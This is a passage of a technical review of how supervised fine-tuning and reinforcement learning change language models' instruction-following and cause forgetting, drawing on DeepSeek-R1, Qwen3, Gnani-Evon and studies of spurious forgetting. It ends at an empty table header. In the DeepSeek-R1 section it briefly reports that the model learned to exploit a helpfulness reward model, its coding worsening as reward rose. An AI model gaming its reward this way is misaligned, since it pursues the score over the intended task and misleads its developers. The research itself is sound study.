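Fu and colleagues also built their own benchmark, MathIF, which adds one to three checkable instructions to each maths problem, such as answering in Chinese, avoiding commas or using exactly three bullet points. The 420 problems range from primary-school exercises to competition questions. The best of the 23 reasoning models tested followed every instruction on only 50.7 per cent of the problems.

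They then trained several base models in different ways on the same pool of about 40,000 maths problems. For SFT they used 18,000 correct solutions from a stronger reasoning model, QwQ-32B. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Training | All instructions followed on MathIF | Average on five maths tests |
|---|---|---|
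| None (base model) | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| SFT | 7.9 | 23.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 32.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5 | 28.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only, with a small extra reward for marking off the reasoning | 14.5 | 24.8 |

SFT halved the instruction-following score. Reinforcement learning after SFT raised the maths score by almost ten points but did not change the instruction-following score. Reinforcement learning alone reduced instruction-following less, and with the extra reward it hardly reduced it at all, although the maths gain was also smaller.

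This is the cleanest comparison of the two methods here, but it depends on one model. On the other three base models, no method changed the MathIF score by more than about two points, which could be chance with 420 prompts. The experiment also started from base models, which had little instruction-following to lose, so it doesn't show how much a finished assistant would lose under each method.

### How reasoning before an answer can lower compliance

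Some of the loss may come from reasoning before answering rather than from a change in what the model has learned. The instruction-tuned models in the first table answered directly, while their successors wrote out long reasoning first, so comparing them mixes the two effects.

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of reasoning from the effect of training by leaving the models' weights unchanged. Each model received the same requests twice, once as written and once with a prompt to reason step by step before answering. Of the 13 models, 12 scored lower on IFEval when they reasoned. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2 to 59.0 and Llama 3.1 70B from 85.6 to 77.3, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only slightly, from 90.6 to 90.2. The exception was Mixtral, which rose from 53.0 to 56.4.

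The researchers then read the cases where reasoning had changed the outcome. Reasoning tended to help with structure, such as producing valid JSON, and with unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It tended to hurt when a request combined a substantial topic with a simple mechanical rule. The model planned the content without accounting for the word limit, or added a helpful explanation that broke the rule, such as an English translation when asked to respond only in a foreign language.

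Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws the model's attention away from the instruction. They measured how strongly the model attended to the tokens stating each constraint while it wrote the final answer, and found that this attention was weaker after reasoning. Fu and colleagues similarly propose that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer.

To test whether the distance between a constraint and the answer makes models ignore the constraint, Fu and colleagues repeated it at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. Qwen3-32B's MathIF score rose from 43.8 to 59.3, while its maths accuracy fell from 70.0 to 63.8. The model could evidently follow many of the instructions it had been ignoring. It is less clear that distance was the cause, because a reminder might help at any distance.

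The evidence on reasoning length has a similar weakness. Models followed fewer instructions when they reasoned for longer, but harder problems also lead to longer reasoning. A more direct experiment continued reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with different caps on response length. Before this training, the model scored 17.1 on MathIF and averaged 36.1 in maths. After training with a cap of 1,000 tokens, it scored 19.0 on MathIF and 28.7 in maths. With a cap of 8,000, it scored 14.3 and 39.8. These changes fit the theory that longer reasoning weakens instruction-following, but differences of two or three points on MathIF are close to what chance could produce.

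### DeepSeek-R1, stage by stage

In the pipeline that produced DeepSeek-R1, later training restored instruction-following after a stage that did not teach it. Guo and colleagues report scores for the finished model, three intermediate checkpoints (Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3) and an earlier experimental model, R1-Zero.

| | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Reinforcement learning on the base model | First SFT, from the base model | Reinforcement learning on Dev1 | Second SFT, from the base model | Reinforcement learning on Dev3 |
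| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |

The IFEval score rises at each of the four steps in the row, but only two of those steps continued from the previous column's weights. Both rounds of SFT restarted from the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, so Dev3 learned from the earlier stages only through its training data.

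R1-Zero had no SFT. Its training rewarded correct answers and the use of tags to separate the reasoning from the answer. It became very good at competition maths, but it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response and followed all the instructions in fewer than half of the IFEval prompts. Because it had not yet been taught to follow instructions, the low score doesn't show that reinforcement learning had damaged this ability.

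To make Dev1, Guo and colleagues collected correct, readable solutions from R1-Zero, rewrote them in a conversational style and fine-tuned the base model on them. They report that this dataset had thousands of examples, though some other accounts give much higher figures. Dev1 scored 25 points higher than R1-Zero on IFEval but 19 points lower on AIME. They attribute the lower AIME score to the small dataset.

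Dev2 is the most informative step for judging whether reinforcement learning weakens instruction-following. The model was rewarded for solving problems that a program could check, with a bonus for keeping its reasoning in one language. Its AIME score rose by 15 points, while its IFEval score went from 71.7 to 72.0, a difference too small to count as a change on a test of that size.

Dev3's training data included about 600,000 reasoning examples from the model produced by the first round of reinforcement learning, with wrong answers removed. That filtering may be why Dev3 scored higher on AIME than Dev2. The other 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and software work, and many came from the SFT data of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek's ordinary assistant.

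For some of these general requests, the team also had DeepSeek-V3 write out reasoning before the answer, and human annotators checked the results. Guo and colleagues found that this reasoning helped the model interpret requests, partly because it identified the format constraints. This is the opposite of the failure Li and colleagues describe. Reasoning that restates a word limit is probably better for compliance than reasoning that only plans the content.

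The last stage of R1's training ran for 1,700 steps, but general prompts and reward models for helpfulness and safety were added only for the final 400. With longer training on the helpfulness reward, the model had learned to exploit it, and its coding got worse as its reward rose. Over the whole stage, IFEval rose by 5.2 points and AlpacaEval by 25.5, while AIME rose by only 1.7. R1's developers link its IFEval result to the instruction-following data in the final rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning.

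After two rounds of SFT and two of reinforcement learning, R1 still scored 2.8 points lower on IFEval than DeepSeek-V3, which came from the same base model (83.3 against 86.1). R1 was far ahead on AIME (79.8 against 39.2). The reasoning pipeline seems to have roughly caught up with ordinary post-training at following precise instructions.

### Qwen3-32B: a small loss in maths for a large gain elsewhere

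Alibaba's Qwen3-32B is easier to interpret because each training stage continued from the weights of the one before. The developers first ran SFT on reasoning traces, keeping this stage short to leave room for later improvement. They then used reinforcement learning on about 4,000 reasoning problems.

A second round of SFT then taught the model to answer without visible reasoning when a user asks for that. The data for this new behaviour included instruction-following, writing and translation. To protect the old behaviour, the developers drew the reasoning examples from the model's own successful answers. A final round of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task, including instruction-following, formatting and tool use.

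The scores below are for the model with reasoning switched on. The developers did not publish matching scores from before the first round of reinforcement learning, so the table can't show whether that round lowered the IFEval score.

| Test | After reasoning RL | After second SFT | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Multi-IF (several turns and languages) | 61.4 | 64.6 | 73.0 |
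| Length control (in-house) | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 |
| Tool use (in-house) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

The model's IFEval score rose 12 points over the two later stages, while its AIME 2024 score fell 2.4. The developers suspect that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model's specialised ability on hard problems, and they accepted the loss in return for a more versatile model. On these numbers, the loss was small relative to the gain, since AIME 2024 has 30 problems and 2.4 points is less than one problem.

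Qwen3 can answer with or without reasoning, so its scores in the two modes also help test the claim that reasoning harms compliance. All eight Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, scored higher on IFEval with reasoning on, by 0.2 to 4.7 points. The larger models had been trained to follow instructions in both modes, and the smaller ones had been distilled from the larger ones in both modes. The drop in compliance that Li and colleagues found in earlier models is therefore not an inevitable result of reasoning.

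The finished Qwen3-32B still follows length instructions less well with reasoning than without. On the in-house length-control test, which asks for creative writing of a given length, it scored 73.5 with reasoning and 87.3 without. IFEval contains a few length limits among many other rules, so an overall IFEval score could easily hide this gap.

### Rewarding constraints directly

Many instructions suit reinforcement learning because a program can check whether a response follows them as reliably as it can check arithmetic. Qwen3's final stage used automatic checks for some tasks and judge models for others, and Rufus-Air's instruction-following stage also combined the two.

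When a prompt contains several constraints, the developer has to decide whether to give partial credit. Suppose a prompt has three constraints and the model meets each one 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It meets all three only 2.7 per cent of the time. With an all-or-nothing reward, about 80 per cent of groups of eight responses would contain no success and so provide no training signal for GRPO. If the reward is the fraction of constraints met, rewards differ within nearly every group. But a response can then earn a good reward while breaking the one constraint the user cared about.

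Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, used partial credit in an experiment with a model for English and eight Indian languages. Leaving aside a penalty for malformed answers, their reward was

R = R_task + 0.3 R_lang − 0.3 R_rep

where R_task is the fraction of constraints met, R_lang is the share of words in the answer that use the right script, and R_rep measures repetition. The language term ignores the reasoning, so the model can think in English and answer in Hindi.

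Suppose a Hindi request has four constraints. A response that meets three of them, with 90 per cent of its words in Hindi script, receives 0.75 for the constraints and a language bonus of 0.27, for a total of 1.02. An English response that meets the same three receives 0.75. In a group of eight with four of each, the Hindi responses score 0.135 above the mean and the English ones 0.135 below. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these differences into advantages of about 1 and −1, so even a modest bonus can determine which language the model learns to use.

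When the team rewarded only Indian-language answers, the model began to answer English questions in Indian scripts. They fixed this by making about a tenth of the training data English prompts with Latin as the target script.

### One SFT checkpoint, two rewards

That experiment was a side branch of Gnani-Evon, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Indian company Gnani.AI. The released version started from the same SFT checkpoint but trained with a different reward, on maths problems, multiple-choice questions, JSON output and office tasks with tools. Its reward did not cover general instruction-following or the language of the answer.

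| Test | After SFT | Released version, after RL | Side branch, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, English | 66.4 | 82.8 | 86.9 |
| IndicIFEval, translated prompts | 37.5 | 49.9 | 63.3 |
| IndicIFEval, "grounded" prompts | 40.5 | 33.1 | 60.0 |
| XQuAD-Indic (finding answers in a passage) | 36.5 | 17.2 | 50.4 |
| MATH | 48.7 | 84.8 | 86.8 |
| GPQA | 38.2 | 65.0 | 60.0 |

English IFEval rose by 16 points in the released version, although the reward did not include the skill it tests. The JSON tasks may explain some of this, since they reward output that exactly matches a stated specification. Reinforcement learning may also have fixed a general fault in how the SFT model presented its answers. Raj and colleagues attribute over 80 per cent of the gain on MATH to the model putting its final answer in the required box more often, but they don't offer a similar breakdown for IFEval.

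The score on the Hindi version of IFEval fell from 52.7 to 50.6, a drop small enough to ignore by itself but striking next to the gain in English. The clearest damage was to the choice of language. On XQuAD-Indic, where the answers should be in an Indian language, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7 to 91.7 per cent.

Raj and colleagues argue that the model could still read these languages and lost only its tendency to answer in them. Accuracy rose among the answers that were still in the right script, though they acknowledge that the rise could partly reflect which questions the model answered in that script.

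They also report that English responses earned 0.17 more reward on average during training. GRPO compares responses only within a prompt, so this difference matters only to the extent that English did better on the same prompts. If it did, the reward pushed the model towards English throughout training. Guo and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without their bonus for consistent language. The model mixed languages more and more as training went on without the bonus. Adding it kept the language stable but made coding slightly worse.

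The instruction-following tests probably understate the harm in Evon's case, because a program that counts bullet points counts them in any language. In one evaluation of the released version, 28.7 per cent of responses to the grounded prompts passed, but only 5.4 per cent of responses were in the right script, so most of the passing responses must have been in the wrong one.

Scores on that test also vary widely. Three evaluations of the same released model gave 28.7, 33.1 and 63.9, so the fall from 40.5 to 33.1 is weak evidence of a loss. This variation also makes the side branch's higher score less convincing. The XQuAD-Indic result is stronger evidence because a second reading test showed the same switch to English.

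The side branch differed from the released version in several ways, so its gains can't all be attributed to the language bonus. When a task called for two tool calls in one message, the side branch almost always made only one and left the other for its next turn. Its score on one such test fell from 69.5 after SFT to 0.5. The training environment had always returned a result after each call, so making one call at a time worked well there.

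Rewarding general helpfulness can also make a model follow instructions less exactly. When Raj and colleagues continued training the side branch with rewards from a judge model, the resulting model began putting short answers in full sentences. Its responses usually still contained the correct words, but scores fell by 24 to 38 points on tests that required only those words.

### What decides the direction

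The same SFT data can raise one model's score and lower another's. DeepSeek's base model reached 78.1 on IFEval after fine-tuning on the company's 800,000 examples, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 90.4 to 78.7 after fine-tuning on the same data. The two final scores are close partly by luck, since a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the same examples reached only 72.5. But imitation pulls a model towards the behaviour in the examples, whatever it could do before, so a model that already follows instructions better than the examples teach can get worse.

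The table below includes only stages that continued from an existing model's weights, which makes the before-and-after scores easier to compare.

| Stage | Method | Was instruction-following part of it? | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B → s1 | SFT on another model's reasoning | No | 81.0 → 58.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → R1 distillation | SFT on another model's reasoning | A small share of the tokens | 90.4 → 78.7 |
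| DeepSeek Dev1 → Dev2 | RL | No | 71.7 → 72.0 |
| Gnani-Evon, released version | RL | Only JSON output | 66.4 → 82.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, second SFT | SFT, partly on its own reasoning | Yes | 73.0 → 78.4 |
| DeepSeek Dev3 → R1 | RL | Yes, near the end | 78.1 → 83.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, general RL | RL | Yes | 78.4 → 85.0 |

The effect seems to depend most on what the stage trains on. All three stages that deliberately included instruction-following raised the score, whether they used SFT or reinforcement learning. Qwen3's second SFT stage shows that SFT on a reasoning model does not always harm instruction-following.

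Leaving instruction-following out of reasoning training has less predictable effects. DeepSeek's first round of reinforcement learning did not change its IFEval score, while Evon's raised its score a great deal in English. Evon started from a lower score and was trained on JSON tasks, but the two models differ in too many other ways to say which difference mattered. Such a gain is also hard to rely on, since Evon's did not carry over to Hindi.

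The effect of the training method is harder to isolate. In the table, both large losses came from imitating another model's outputs, and no reinforcement learning stage lowered English IFEval. This fits other evidence that training a model on its own outputs, as reinforcement learning does, disturbs its earlier skills less. But the two imitation stages also had little or no instruction-following data, so imitation may not be the whole cause. DeepSeek's first round of reinforcement learning had no such data either and did not lower the score, though it trained a different model on different problems. Only the Qwen2.5 7B experiment changed the method while keeping the problems the same, and reinforcement learning lowered the score there too, but by less than SFT did.

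## How forgetting between stages is measured, and why reinforcement learning causes less

A benchmark score can stay the same through a training stage while many of the answers behind it change. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly both before and after the stage may have kept the same 70, or it may have lost 12 of them and gained 12 others. In the second case, anyone who relied on one of the lost answers is worse off, because learning a fact about chemistry, for example, doesn't make up for forgetting one about history.

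### Counting lost and gained answers

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compare a model's answer to each question before and after a training stage. They count a change from right to wrong as forgetting and a change from wrong to right as backward transfer.

Most tests of knowledge are multiple-choice, so luck produces some changes in both directions. The researchers correct for this by assuming that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among k options. For every k − 1 wrong guesses there should then be one lucky one. If the model's accuracy is a, the share of questions it gets right by luck is

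x = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

The share of answers expected to be lost by chance is x before the stage multiplied by the error rate after it. The share expected to be gained by chance is the error rate before the stage multiplied by x after it. Subtracting these from the observed losses and gains gives the corrected figures.

In the example, suppose each question has four options. The lucky share is 0.30/3, or 10 per cent, so the model knew 60 of the 100 answers. The chance term is 0.10 × 0.30, or 3 per cent. Subtracting it leaves 9 per cent lost and 9 per cent gained. Although its score is unchanged, the model has forgotten 9 of the 60 answers it knew, about one in seven.

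The correction is probably too small when a model's knowledge is stable. It multiplies the lucky guesses by the overall error rate of 30 per cent, but a model that guessed at a question once will probably guess again, and will then be wrong 75 per cent of the time. If a model knew the same 60 of 100 answers before and after training and guessed afresh at the other 40, luck alone would make it appear to forget 7.5 per cent of the answers and learn another 7.5 per cent. The correction would subtract only 3 percentage points from each figure.

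Real models seem to guess more consistently than that. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the reasoning model INTELLECT-2 had hardly changed from its starting model. After the correction, it lost 1.3 per cent and gained 1.4 per cent, which gives a rough idea of the noise for a strong model. Weaker models guess more often, so their figures are probably noisier.

### What released models lost and gained

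Harmon and colleagues applied these measures to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. The table shows some of the corrected results, as percentages of all questions.

| Training | Resulting model | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuning of a base model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| | Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 6.7 | 8.2 |
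| Reasoning training of a base model | R1-distilled Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| | R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| | QwQ-32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 32B | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | OpenThinker2 32B | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

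Llama 3.1 8B's gains and losses from instruction-tuning almost cancel in the average, yet it lost about a fifth of the base model's knowledge. In maths it gained 19.3 points and lost 7.3, while in the group labelled "culture" it gained 3.9 and lost 25.3. That group contains only two tests, on sports and film recommendations, so the result is weak evidence about culture in general.

Reasoning training from a base model led to losses similar to those from instruction-tuning but larger gains, mostly in maths and logic. When it started from an instruction-tuned model, small datasets led to little loss or gain, while large datasets had mixed effects. Broad mixtures of training data seemed to do better than narrow ones, but the researchers found no single factor that explained the results. Averaging a trained model's weights with those of its starting checkpoint did not reliably reduce forgetting.

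Some of the gains probably come from how the researchers ran the tests. They gave base models worked examples in the prompt and, on MMLU, had them answer without reasoning first, whereas the trained models reasoned step by step. This difference alone could raise maths scores.

The losses also include answers that the model may still have known, because the code reasoning models sometimes put their answers inside Python code or replied with a number when the test asked for a letter. A loss of instruction-following can also go entirely undetected by multiple-choice questions. s1.1 forgot little on these tests, but its predecessor, s1, had lost 23 points on IFEval, which measures instruction-following.

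### SFT and reinforcement learning from the same starting model

Released models differ in too many ways to show which training method causes more forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compares methods more directly. The researchers trained each of four instruction-tuned models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on one of three tasks: following checkable instructions, answering MMLU questions, or solving Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They measured forgetting as the average drop in performance on the other two tasks, on the MATH benchmark and on two safety tests.

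Each model went through three kinds of training: SFT on correct answers from a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B; SFT on correct answers that the model itself had generated before training; and reinforcement learning with GRPO. The table compares GRPO with SFT on the larger model's answers. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

| Model and training task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on the task | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
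|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO caused far less forgetting in all six rows, and in four of them its gain was either within a point of SFT's or much larger. SFT improved instruction-following more, however. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports that further reinforcement learning on R1-distilled Qwen models caused negligible losses on IFEval.

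Using the model's own answers for SFT did not prevent forgetting. After training on MMLU, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks when SFT used its own answers, 28.9 when SFT used the larger model's answers, and 0.3 with GRPO. The model had written its answers before training, so they no longer matched its outputs once its weights had changed. When Chen and colleagues had the model generate new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT reached a similar score on the new task with little or no forgetting. Generating answers once per pass takes much less compute than generating them at every step.

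The researchers also tested whether GRPO causes little forgetting because of its KL penalty or because it compares each answer with the rest of its group. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for the Llama models trained on instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't make this comparison, also forgot little. They learned much less than the GRPO models in most cases, which may have helped them forget less, but the GRPO models learned a great deal without forgetting more. The results therefore point to fresh, on-policy data as the main reason reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

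This is a little surprising, because SFT penalizes a model for giving a low probability to any answer in the data, so one might expect it to preserve a wider range of behaviour than reinforcement learning, which concentrates on whatever earns reward. Chen and colleagues explored this with simple bell curves in place of a language model. When the model had a single curve, which had to move from old behaviour to new, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than SFT. When it had separate curves for old and new behaviour, reinforcement learning moved the new one and left the old one almost unchanged, while SFT also drew probability away from the old one. A language model that already has many kinds of behaviour is probably closer to the second case. But reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was very far from anything the model already did.

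### Distance from the starting model

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes a more general explanation, that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's outputs on the new task. The paper measures this with the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, averaged over prompts from the new task. A developer can calculate it without a test for every old skill.

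The researchers trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, with many different settings for both SFT and GRPO. They then compared each method's best trade-offs between new-task score and retained ability. With GRPO, scores on old tasks barely changed as the model learned the new one. With SFT, they fell further the better the model did on the new task, with the sharpest losses in maths. Across these language models, the KL divergence explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting.

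The researchers also ran a small, more controlled experiment with images. A network learned to tell odd digits from even ones, and any even digit counted as correct for a picture of a 4, so many different sets of outputs could earn a perfect score. Here the KL divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained at most 58 per cent. The researchers then worked out which perfect set of outputs was closest to the starting network's own. SFT on those outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. On this evidence, reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because of the outputs it ends up with, and SFT can match it if the examples are close enough to what the model would already do.

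An example with a single prompt shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 50 per cent of the time, a correct answer in plain words 40 per cent of the time, and a correct answer in formal notation 10 per cent of the time. If reinforcement learning removes the wrong answers and rescales the rest, the model gives the plain answer 80 per cent of the time and the formal one 20 per cent. The KL divergence of the new model from the old is then ln 2, or 0.69. If SFT uses only formal answers and the model learns to imitate them perfectly, the divergence is ln 10, or 2.30. Both models are now always correct, but the SFT model diverges more because it has also stopped giving plain answers.

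Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with right-or-wrong rewards, reinforcement learning converges to the closest perfect solution, which in the example is the 80–20 split. The formula for preference training gives the same result as β approaches zero. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) similarly shows, in a simple linear model of SFT, that even when every example is correct, fitting the examples' style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers and disturb what the model learned earlier.

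KL divergence predicts forgetting less reliably outside these experiments. In the study by Chen and colleagues, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52, so it explained about a quarter of the variation. GRPO had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting, as the theory predicts. But of the two kinds of SFT, the one that moved the model further sometimes caused less forgetting. When Qwen2.5 1.5B was trained on MMLU with its own answers, for example, its divergence was 3.0 and it lost 14.0 points. With the larger model's answers, its divergence was 9.2 and it lost 11.9 points. These divergences are rough estimates from 100 examples. Shenfeld and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot explain why a large change on the new task damages old skills.

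### How much of the gap comes from the learning rate

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that SFT need not cause as much forgetting as earlier comparisons found. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated the experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B had lost 38.5 points after SFT on MMLU. With a lower learning rate and a smaller batch size (the number of examples used for each update), SFT matched GRPO's score on MMLU with essentially no loss elsewhere.

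The same pattern appeared when Qwen2.5 7B learned to use tools. Two SFT runs scored within about 1 point of each other on the new task, but one retained 9.3 points more on the old tasks. Selecting by the new-task score alone would have picked the run that forgot more. When the new task was answering science questions, choosing settings this way gained 2.2 points on the new task but lost a further 7.1 on the old ones.

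This contradicts part of *Retaining by Doing*, where a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but SFT scored lower than it did at the higher rate, even after more passes through the data. That test used the model's own answers and may not have included the best settings. *RL's Razor* is harder to dismiss on these grounds because it tried many settings for both methods. Joshi and colleagues used two of the same tasks, but with a larger model.

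Joshi and colleagues also compared SFT with an on-policy method called self-distillation fine-tuning, in which the model writes its own answer and a copy of it that can see the example answer supplies the target for each token. With settings chosen for both learning and retention, the two methods were close on science and tool use. But on questions from the American bar exam, self-distillation gained 18.5 points and SFT gained 7.3 when the researchers allowed a loss of at most 3 points on old skills. Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. On-policy training therefore still seems to help on some tasks.

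Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, isolated the effect of the training text's source more carefully. They trained small models to match the token probabilities of larger ones, and changed only whether the small or the large model generated the text. At the lower of two learning rates, average scores on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11 to 14 points. Which model generated the text mattered much less than the learning rate. In a finer comparison on one task, the small model usually forgot slightly less when the large model generated the text.

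That result is strong evidence that on-policy text doesn't always protect old skills. It doesn't directly explain forgetting in reinforcement learning, though, because the large model in these experiments corrected every token, whereas GRPO uses only a score for each answer and can reinforce only what the model being trained already produces. Those limits may keep it closer to the starting model at a given learning rate.

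The importance of training settings may also explain why Harmon and colleagues saw no clear difference between SFT and reinforcement learning in released models. The patterns of forgetting looked similar, so they grouped the two together. The best comparison is between two models trained from the same base model. QwQ-32B, which had reinforcement learning, lost 5.4 per cent of answers, and the R1-distilled Qwen 32B, which had only SFT, lost 6.0 per cent. Developers usually check a model on a range of tests before releasing it, so they may have discarded the SFT runs that forgot most.

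The comparison is imperfect because the two developers used different data, and a model described as trained with reinforcement learning may also have been through SFT. Results for such models also varied widely. INTELLECT-2 lost 1.3 per cent, while Qwen2.5-Math 7B Instruct, which was trained with GRPO, lost 21.4 per cent, mainly because it did not follow the prompt properly. Controlled experiments are better evidence about the method, and they suggest that reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting at ordinary settings. The released models show that this advantage can be small in practice.

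### Erased skills and skills no longer called up

A model that answers a question wrongly after training may still have the knowledge but respond as if the question called for something else. For instance, after SFT on Countdown puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 41.6 to 0.0 on AlpacaEval. Two passes through a set of arithmetic puzzles probably did not erase everything the model knew about answering ordinary requests, and it is more likely that the model had stopped giving ordinary replies.

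In Chen and colleagues' summary, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) argue that a language model has to infer from the prompt which of many tasks to perform, and that fine-tuning can bias this inference towards the new task. A carefully chosen prompt can then bring the old ability back. If it does, the ability must have survived fine-tuning, because changing a prompt does not change the weights.

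Adding a few worked examples to the prompt provides a similar test. Harmon and colleagues found that models given extra pretraining on code appeared to have forgotten a great deal when asked questions in a chat format. Asked who was president of the United States, such a model might answer and then continue with code, which made its answer hard to extract. The measured forgetting was much smaller when the prompt included worked examples. Joshi and colleagues saw a related pattern after SFT, with most of the losses on tests that required the model to write something, such as code or a solution to a maths problem, while scores on multiple-choice tests were fairly stable.

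These tests are informative only when they succeed, because if a new prompt fails to restore an ability, the ability may be gone or the prompt may be the wrong one.

Brief retraining is a more powerful test, but it could teach the skill again instead of uncovering it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, avoided this problem with invented biographies. Their experiment had four steps:

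1. They pretrained a model on facts about 100,000 fictional people, such as their birthdays and employers.
2. They trained it to answer questions about those people, which it did almost perfectly.
3. They trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell to about 10 per cent.
4. They took copies of the model from different points in step 3, retrained each on half of the original questions for one pass, and tested it on the other half.

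After retraining, accuracy returned to nearly 100 per cent for copies from the first 150 steps, and to 96 per cent for the copy from the end of step 3. The retraining questions did not contain the answers to the test questions, so a model that had lost those facts would have scored close to zero. Almost all of the apparent forgetting was therefore a failure to use knowledge the model still had.

This design works well for facts because knowing one person's birthday doesn't help with another's. It is harder to apply to a general skill. If a model regains its maths ability after training on a few hundred problems, it may have learned some of that ability from the problems. A fairer test would give the same retraining to a similar model that never had the skill, and compare how quickly the two improve.

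Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* how new facts can hide old ones. Questions about different people's hometowns have similar representations inside a model. If the new answers all come from a limited set of cities, early training shifts the answers to every hometown question towards those cities, including questions about people the model already knew. The new cities then outrank the old answers, but the differences between the old facts mostly survive. In their small models, this shared shift partly reversed as the model learned the new facts individually. Recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered without further training on them, and then slowly declined as changes to individual facts built up.

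The researchers also trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on facts about invented people and saw the same collapse, recovery and slow decline. When they trained it on real products and their manufacturers instead, recall of the old facts kept falling and never recovered, which looked more like permanent loss. But subtracting the largest single direction of change from each weight matrix restored most of the old facts in that case too, while subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. Removing the largest direction also made the model worse at recalling the new facts, so the method is more useful as a test of what the model still stores than as a repair.

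Palit and colleagues found that a higher learning rate deepened the collapse in a small model. Some of the damage that Joshi and colleagues attribute to aggressive SFT settings may therefore be lost access to skills the model still has, and a later stage could restore that access with relatively little training. Neither the Joshi study nor *Retaining by Doing* tested how much of the loss was recoverable, so their scores don't show whether a model lost a skill or only stopped using it.

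## Fine-tuning a finished assistant: effects on instruction-following and refusals

Many organizations take a released assistant and train it further on a new language, a specialist subject or a single task. They usually lack the original developer's post-training data, so they cannot simply repeat the stages that taught the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If they test only the new skill, they may not notice that the model has become worse at either.

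### A Turkish reasoning model

Qwen3.5-27B is an open model from Alibaba that reasons before it answers. On hard questions in Turkish, it tended to switch to English when reasoning. In *TÜDÜM*, Bingöl and Türkoğlu (2026) trained it to reason in Turkish so that Turkish speakers could check how it reached an answer.

Training began with SFT on 15,991 examples. About 60 per cent were maths problems with Turkish solutions from another model, and 32 per cent were science questions. Only 4 per cent gave practice with system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives an assistant. The second stage used GRPO on 2,339 maths problems, with rewards for correct answers, the right format and Turkish text, and a penalty for very long responses.

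| Test | Released model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
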